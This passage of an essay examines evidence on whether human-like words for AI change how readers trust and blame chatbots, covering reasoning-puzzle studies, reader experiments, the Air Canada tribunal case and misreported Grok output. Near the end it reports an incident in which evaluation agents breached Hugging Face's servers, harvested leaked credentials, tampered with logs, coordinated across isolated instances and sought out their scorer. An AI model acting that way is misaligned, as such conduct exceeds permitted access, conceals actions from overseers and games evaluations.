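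Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out something similar by turning off random sampling in DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy collapsed anyway, so unlucky sampling wasn't the main cause. But the probabilities themselves could still contain small errors that make the most probable next move wrong one time in a hundred. Another of their findings is hard to explain with a constant error rate, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but lasted beyond move 100 with ten.

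### Later models on the same puzzles

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models the winning strategy for two of Apple's puzzles, so the models only had to carry it out. They usually did best when each move was a fresh call that showed them only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. In Checker Jumping, they clustered at a few positions, where OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time. Other models got stuck at different positions. Asking again doesn't fix these errors, because the model keeps giving the same wrong move.

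Pushkin and Abbé therefore added software that made the model look eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved Checker Jumping with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. In Apple's tests, models' accuracy had collapsed at around four checkers of each colour, or 24 moves. The newer model did much better, but it also had the strategy and the extra software.

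*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents an even more elaborate system, which completed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. The system split the work into single moves and had repeated model calls vote on them, so no model wrote a million moves of reasoning. The claim that something thought its way through the puzzle could only apply to the whole system of software and model calls, and most of those calls dealt with moving one disk.

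Models working alone still have limits. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy dropped suddenly, often by more than 50%, once a puzzle passed a certain difficulty, and that longer reasoning didn't reliably help. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the thresholds may have changed.

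Utsho and colleagues propose that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually, while pattern matching should collapse. Their own calculations undermine this test. They note that if each step succeeds with probability p, a solution of L steps succeeds with probability of about pᴸ, which falls sharply in long puzzles. A system that understood the method perfectly but occasionally made a mistake would therefore collapse too.

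They also define reasoning as a sequence of valid steps that reaches the goal. Under that definition, someone who played 200 correct moves and then put a large disk on a small one was not reasoning. That standard is sensible for marking a puzzle but much stricter than the ordinary meaning of "reasoning". These experiments show how reliably a model follows a method over many steps. The results can be evidence that it hasn't mastered the method, but not that it doesn't think at all, unless thinking requires more reliability than people have.

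### People's accounts of their own reasoning

People also leave out hints when they explain how they solved a problem. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier asked volunteers to tie together two strings that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both. When they got stuck, he brushed against one string, as if by accident, and set it swinging. Many then quickly thought of tying a weight to a string and swinging it like a pendulum. But when Maier asked how they had come up with the idea, fewer than a third mentioned the moving string.

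Nisbett and Wilson discussed Maier's experiment alongside their own work with shoppers and stockings. They argued that people explaining their behaviour often infer a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. Maier's volunteers were surely thinking, even though most of them gave an incomplete account of it. So mentioning only a quarter of the hints doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't thinking. The two percentages come from such different tasks that their similarity means little.

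Maier's experiment is only loosely comparable to a model's written reasoning, because Maier questioned people after they had solved the problem, while a model writes its reasoning before it answers. Talking aloud while working is a closer human equivalent. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that such commentary is generally more trustworthy than later explanations, because people report what they currently have in mind. Maier's experiment is a better match for the explanation Claude 3.5 Haiku produced after adding 36 and 59, according to which it had carried the one.

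The human experiments answer one objection to the word "thinking", but inaccurate reports aren't evidence of thinking either. We still believe that people think when their explanations turn out to be wrong, because we have many other reasons to believe it. For a model, those other reasons are in dispute.

None of these experiments on people resembles the swapped mazes. A pupil may learn long division from a teacher who explains it badly, but we wouldn't expect her to do just as well if the working she copied out always belonged to a different sum from the one she was given.

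## Evidence about readers: what mental words do to trust and blame

Someone who reads that a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinated" may expect things of it that nothing inside the network supports. Critics of mental vocabulary believe this happens often and does harm. Researchers can test these claims without settling whether models think, because the claims are about readers.

As early as 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it implemented some part of understanding.

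McDermott proposed renaming as a check on researchers' reasoning, and he left open the possibility that G0034 would pass. The check still works. Someone who has labelled a feature in a network "known answer" could rename it G0034 and ask which conclusions still hold.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote McDermott and extend his complaint to journalists, companies and the public. Emily Bender is a linguist and Nanna Inie studies how people use technology. They argue that human-like descriptions oversell products, encourage misplaced trust and keep the people who build the products from being held to account. Put as predictions, their claims are roughly these:

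1. Readers trust a system more when a text describes it in mental terms.
2. Readers overestimate what the system can do.
3. When the system causes harm, readers blame it more and its makers less.

To test a prediction of this kind, an experimenter can give randomly chosen readers two versions of a text that differ only in wording.

### What the replacements gain and lose

In June 2026 the same two researchers published a list of substitutes, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. They admit some are clunky but don't think this is necessarily bad, since it can make people stop and consider what the technology does. The table includes assessments of seven of the substitutes.

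| Usual phrase | Replacement | Gain in accuracy | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Automatic transcription | Says what the software produces | Leaves out software that obeys spoken commands |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Says who acted | Doesn't say whether it helped |
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation | Makes no claim about intelligence | Doesn't fit all AI, as Bender and Inie note |
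| Goal | Success condition | Doesn't suggest desire | Merges what developers measure with what the system ends up pursuing |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator | Reminds readers that no person is replying | Suggests a rehearsal, although people act on the replies |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | Warns that the software can change things and may be unreliable | Becomes false if somebody verifies it, and "manipulator" still sounds like a person |
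| Hallucination | Undesirable output | Doesn't suggest perception or illness | Covers rude, tedious and unwelcome replies as well as false ones |

The replacement for "hallucination" is probably the weakest. A correct diagnosis may be very undesirable to the patient, and someone filling in a form may be happy with a false birthday. "False statement" would avoid the same associations and be more precise.

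Bender and Inie add that the system does not fundamentally distinguish desirable from undesirable outputs. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly writes that a model performs "the exact same operation" whether it outputs a fact or a fabrication. Karpathy makes the same point, which is true of the sampling loop but not of everything that happens inside it.

The most useful replacements name the people whom the original wording leaves out. Bender and Inie object to saying that AI systems "need more and more power every year". Here, as in many of the "needs" sentences in the news-corpus study, the verb doesn't describe a mental state, but the sentence leaves out the companies that decide to build larger data centres.

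### Whether human-like descriptions raise trust

Bender and Inie had already tested the claim about trust, together with two colleagues, in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024). They invented 16 products, including a legal adviser, a shopping app and a drone system, and paired similar ones. They wrote two short pitches for each product, one with human-like wording and one without. A personal assistant named Cameron, for example, was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one pitch and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other.

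The 954 participants compared the eight pairs of products, each with one human-like pitch and one plain one. Depending on the survey version, they were asked which product they would trust more for themselves, which they thought would give its users better output, or both.

On the question about personal trust, people chose the human-like pitch 2,544 times out of 4,985, or 51%, when about half would be expected if wording made no difference. With so many choices, the true figure is unlikely to be much above 52% or 53%.

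People did prefer the human-like pitches for some products. In the first round, the human-like pitches for recommender systems and personal assistants used words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", and people chose them 56.5% of the time. In the second round, the researchers used words for thinking in the pitches for tutoring and shopping apps, where they had no such effect (49.8%). The pitches for recommenders and assistants now used verbs of action, and people still preferred the human-like versions (55%). The preference therefore seems to have had more to do with the products than with words for thinking.

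Participants had to pick a product even if they distrusted both, and many explained that they had chosen the lesser of two evils. The experiment therefore measures which pitch people preferred, not how far they would rely on a product. Even so, the result is a problem for the claim that human-like language promotes misplaced trust. Bender and Inie repeated that claim in January 2026 without discussing their own finding.

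A single term can have a larger effect, though not always the one critics would expect. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, gave 622 people a short story about a worker named Chris, in which a system either assigned him a machine component to check or evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls. Depending on the group, the system was called an algorithm, an automated system, artificial intelligence, a computer program, a robot or a sophisticated statistical model. Another group read about a human manager instead.

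In the story about evaluating calls, readers trusted "artificial intelligence" less than "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". Langer and colleagues describe this as an overall difference, but the way they set up their regression limits the comparison to that story. In the story about machine components, readers rated "sophisticated statistical model" least favourably.

This result complicates the advice to replace "AI" with something more technical. A technical name makes a system sound less like a person, but in a story about judging someone's work, it also made the system seem more trustworthy. The story gave readers no reason to think the "statistical model" was better than the "artificial intelligence".

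### How capable the system seems

Wording has a clearer effect on general impressions of ability. In another experiment, Langer and colleagues gave each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked them to rate what it referred to. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than "machine learning", "algorithm", "automated system" or "decision support system", and as more human-like than most of the other terms. The term used accounted for 18% of the variation in competence ratings and 14% of the variation in human-likeness ratings. Bender and Inie mention a finding of this kind to support their case.

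The same participants also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather, evaluating X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these judgements. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a person led participants to think of every system simply as "not a human". The impression of competence may also have been vague and disappeared once people had a specific task in mind. Judgements about specific tasks matter more than a general impression to someone deciding whether to look up a drug dose with a chatbot.

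Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts. Their 815 participants, English speakers in the United States, read seven or eight pages taken from published articles. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, in a human-like or a plain version. One human-like text said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

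Before and after reading, participants answered questions about whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would match doctors and teachers, whether safety tests work, who is responsible for harm, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared how much each group's opinions changed.

They reported the results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that wording makes no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

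For language models alone, seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, about whether AI would match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect. Reading descriptions of language models in human-like terms didn't make people use more of those terms when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards.

Opinions can change in a single sitting, though. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. A text's claims about AI therefore seem to have mattered more than its use of words such as "think".

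These results don't rule out a slow effect. People who have read for years that AI thinks may not change their minds after eight more pages, whether or not those pages use the word. As Hou and colleagues acknowledge, an experiment that lasts under an hour can't measure the effect of those years. But if one headline containing "thinks" noticeably changed how readers see AI, an experiment like this should probably have detected it.

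### Who gets the blame

Wording probably affects blame for what language models do, because it affects blame in stories about people. The psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky asked volunteers to read about a Mrs Smith who reached for a napkin and set a tablecloth on fire. One version said "she toppled the candle", and the other said "the candle toppled". Volunteers who read that she toppled it blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Other researchers have since replicated the result.

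*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* describes a similar experiment about an artwork made with AI. Readers gave the AI more responsibility when the story presented it as an artist than as a tool used by a human artist. This supports the critics, but besides using different verbs, the two stories gave partly different accounts of who had made the work.

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, focused more on grammar. They wrote two versions of a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice and "recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, a company had designed the model to give advice, and the cure "was generated by" it. The researchers kept the answers of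 122 students, who rated how responsible each party was on a scale up to 100.

| Average responsibility | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average blame ratings hardly differ between the versions. The company's is slightly higher in the agent version, although Petersen and Almor had predicted it would be lower. They say the averages are uninformative because many students gave ratings of exactly 0, 50 or 100, so they used a statistical model that also accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that model, the agent version was associated with less blame for the company and, among students with little experience, more blame for the AI.

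Petersen and Almor's data don't fully support their conclusion that agent wording leads everyone to hold companies less responsible. In their model, the effect of the wording depends on experience, so no single estimate applies to everybody. The students also had little experience to compare, with half rating theirs at 10 out of 100 or lower. The two stories differ in content too, since only the agent version says that Dr. A.I. "made an error".

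Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a chatbot giving the wrong opening hours for a restaurant. When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured wording having no effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI's.

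Together, these experiments give fairly weak support to the claim about blame. Describing the AI as an artist can lead readers to assign it more of the responsibility, but changing the verbs alone has had small or inconsistent effects.

### Warnings about false output

None of these experiments compares "hallucination" with another word. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) studied how readers judge false output, but it varied whether readers saw a warning, not the warning's term for the problem.

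They had a version of ChatGPT answer 54 general questions truthfully, then add either subtle or obvious falsehoods to each answer. For one question, the true answer was "white", the subtle version was "pale violet", and the obvious version was a brilliant neon green that space agencies were keeping secret. Each of the 419 participants rated the accuracy of 18 answers from 1 to 5. About half saw a note with every answer saying that the responses "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

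| Type of answer | Average rating without the note | Average rating with the note |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning note made people more suspicious of false answers but not of true ones. The effect was small. Participants identified 32% of the subtle falsehoods as inaccurate with the note and 25% without it. The note had no significant effect on how often people said they liked or would share a false answer.

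The experiment shows that a warning in plain words can help a little. The note didn't contain the word "hallucination", so the experiment didn't test whether "this chatbot may hallucinate" would work better or worse.

Seeing a mistake may affect trust more than any label does. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of the users surveyed said their experience of false output had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Some apparently hadn't known about the problem until the survey showed them an example, and one of them wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." These are self-reports, which may not match how people act.

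The effect of the word "hallucination" would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could show all readers the same wrong birthday from a chatbot, call it a hallucination for half of them and a false statement for the rest, and ask readers how many of the chatbot's other answers they would check. Researchers could also ask whether the chatbot normally knows such things, which would show whether "hallucination" suggests a brief lapse. A few questions about people with psychosis would also test the stigma objection.

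### An airline's chatbot

Critics also point to particular events. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to another page of the website, the airline didn't give these reductions after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

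Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The famous description of the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" comes from Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. He wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting this, and called it "a remarkable submission".

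Rivers held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Petersen and Almor cite the case as an example of a company denying responsibility for what its AI produces. It is a good example, although the attempt failed. Air Canada relied on legal ideas about agents and representatives, and could have made its argument without mental verbs. The argument didn't need a very human-like machine either. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably much simpler than current ones.

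### An apology nobody at the company wrote

In January 2026, news organisations reported that people had used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. A post on Grok's X account then expressed deep regret for one such image and said that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues".

*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) traces how news outlets covered the post. Grok had generated it after a user asked for a "heartfelt apology", but Reuters included it in a story as if it were a statement. xAI had issued no such statement, and its press office had sent Reuters only its stock reply, "legacy media lies". Other outlets adapted the Reuters story. Newsweek's headline said that Grok "Apologizes", and CNBC reported that the bot was fixing lapses in its safeguards. Reuters later amended its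 story.

Readers were therefore told, without evidence, that the company was dealing with the problem. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of harm from treating a chatbot as a speaker, and the company benefited.

Mental verbs were only part of the cause. The Guardian's subheading, "xAI says it is working to improve systems", was wrong even though it applied an ordinary verb to a company. The underlying mistake was treating generated text as a press statement, which was easy to do because the post was in the first person and came from an official-looking account. A rule against writing "Grok apologised" might still have helped, because a reporter who has to write "Grok's output" is more likely to ask what the input was.

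Ball's second example comes from a lawsuit in which lawyers for the publishers Hachette and Cengage accused Google of using books to train its Gemini models without permission. Their complaint said that Gemini had "confirmed" that its training data included a novel by N.K. Jemisin. If an author accused of plagiarism admitted to having read the book, that would be valuable evidence. But a model normally has no access to a record of its training data, so Gemini's reply adds little to the case. The detailed quotations from the novel that Gemini had produced were better evidence.

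Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology whom Ball interviewed, points out that people use human metaphors for cars and ships all the time. She thinks these metaphors become a problem when the thing is similar enough to a person for them to cause mistakes.

### "Rogue" agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers during a cybersecurity evaluation. Sinha objects to descriptions of the incident that used the terms "rogue agency", "sandbox breakouts" and "clandestine coordination". A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to isolate software from other systems. "Breakout" makes a failure of containment sound like a prison escape, and "rogue" draws attention away from the company that set the task, ran the agents and built the sandbox.

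Sinha's own summary says that the agents bypassed barriers, harvested leaked credentials and tampered with logs. These verbs also imply that the agents acted for a purpose, and the incident seems hard to explain without such verbs.

METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

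The mental word "motivated" has a practical use here. An engineer who accepts METR's description would expect agents in a later test to look for the scorer, and would protect it. She wouldn't know what to protect if she had read only that "the system generated undesirable outputs." The intentional stance is meant for this kind of prediction, which she can make without deciding whether the agents wanted anything in the way a person does.

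A sentence can use a mental word and still name the company. For example, "OpenAI's agents tried to find out how OpenAI was scoring them" uses a verb of purpose, "tried", and names the company twice.

### What cases add to experiments

The Grok story shows that experienced reporters, working under ordinary pressure, can mistake generated text for a company's statement. The experiments described here could not have shown this, because their participants read prepared texts about systems they didn't need to rely on. A case also lets people trace how an error spreads, here from a user's request to a post, a wire story and then headlines around the world.

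But a case can't show what would have happened with different words. The outlets might have made the same mistake even if journalists had avoided mental verbs for years. Cases also get noticed because something went wrong. A reporter who saw Grok's post, checked it with xAI and left it out would go unreported, so a collection of cases can't show how common the error is.

Random assignment solves both problems. If two large groups read texts that differ only in wording, a difference in their answers is probably due to the wording, and the researchers can measure its size. But the experiments test only brief exposure and mild consequences. Human-like wording could have almost no effect on the average reader in half an hour and still occasionally contribute to a serious mistake by a journalist or a lawyer.

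### When plain words mislead

Plain descriptions can mislead people too. In a study by Inie and colleagues, one participant preferred the plainly described legal adviser because "this one doesn't use neural networks so it's most likely to be more accurate". The adviser did use neural networks, but the researchers had called them "weighted networks". Another participant, who had read that Cameron used automatic pattern matching, would trust it with personal data "more than any AI".

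These participants distrusted AI and failed to recognise it under another name. Inie and colleagues consider this a significant risk, but the comments were optional, so they don't show how common the misunderstanding was. A company could exploit this misunderstanding to reassure customers who are wary of AI, by accurately describing its product as pattern matching.

Mechanical language can also hide the makers. In the instrument version of Petersen and Almor's story, a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.", which leaves out the company just as "Dr. A.I. recommended" does. "An undesirable output occurred" mentions nobody. Readers can see who is responsible if the writer says that a company released the product, whichever verb the writer uses for the product.

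Descriptions meant to prevent misplaced trust could also lead readers to underestimate what a system can do. Someone told that a model is "only a conversation simulator" might give it access to a company's computers without taking enough precautions, because people don't usually think of a simulator as a security risk.

The plain phrase may also leave out what a user needs to know. Bender and Inie describe all of a model's output as "probabilistically produced synthetic text". That description, like calling every output a hallucination, gives users no reason to check the botanist's birthday more carefully than Einstein's.
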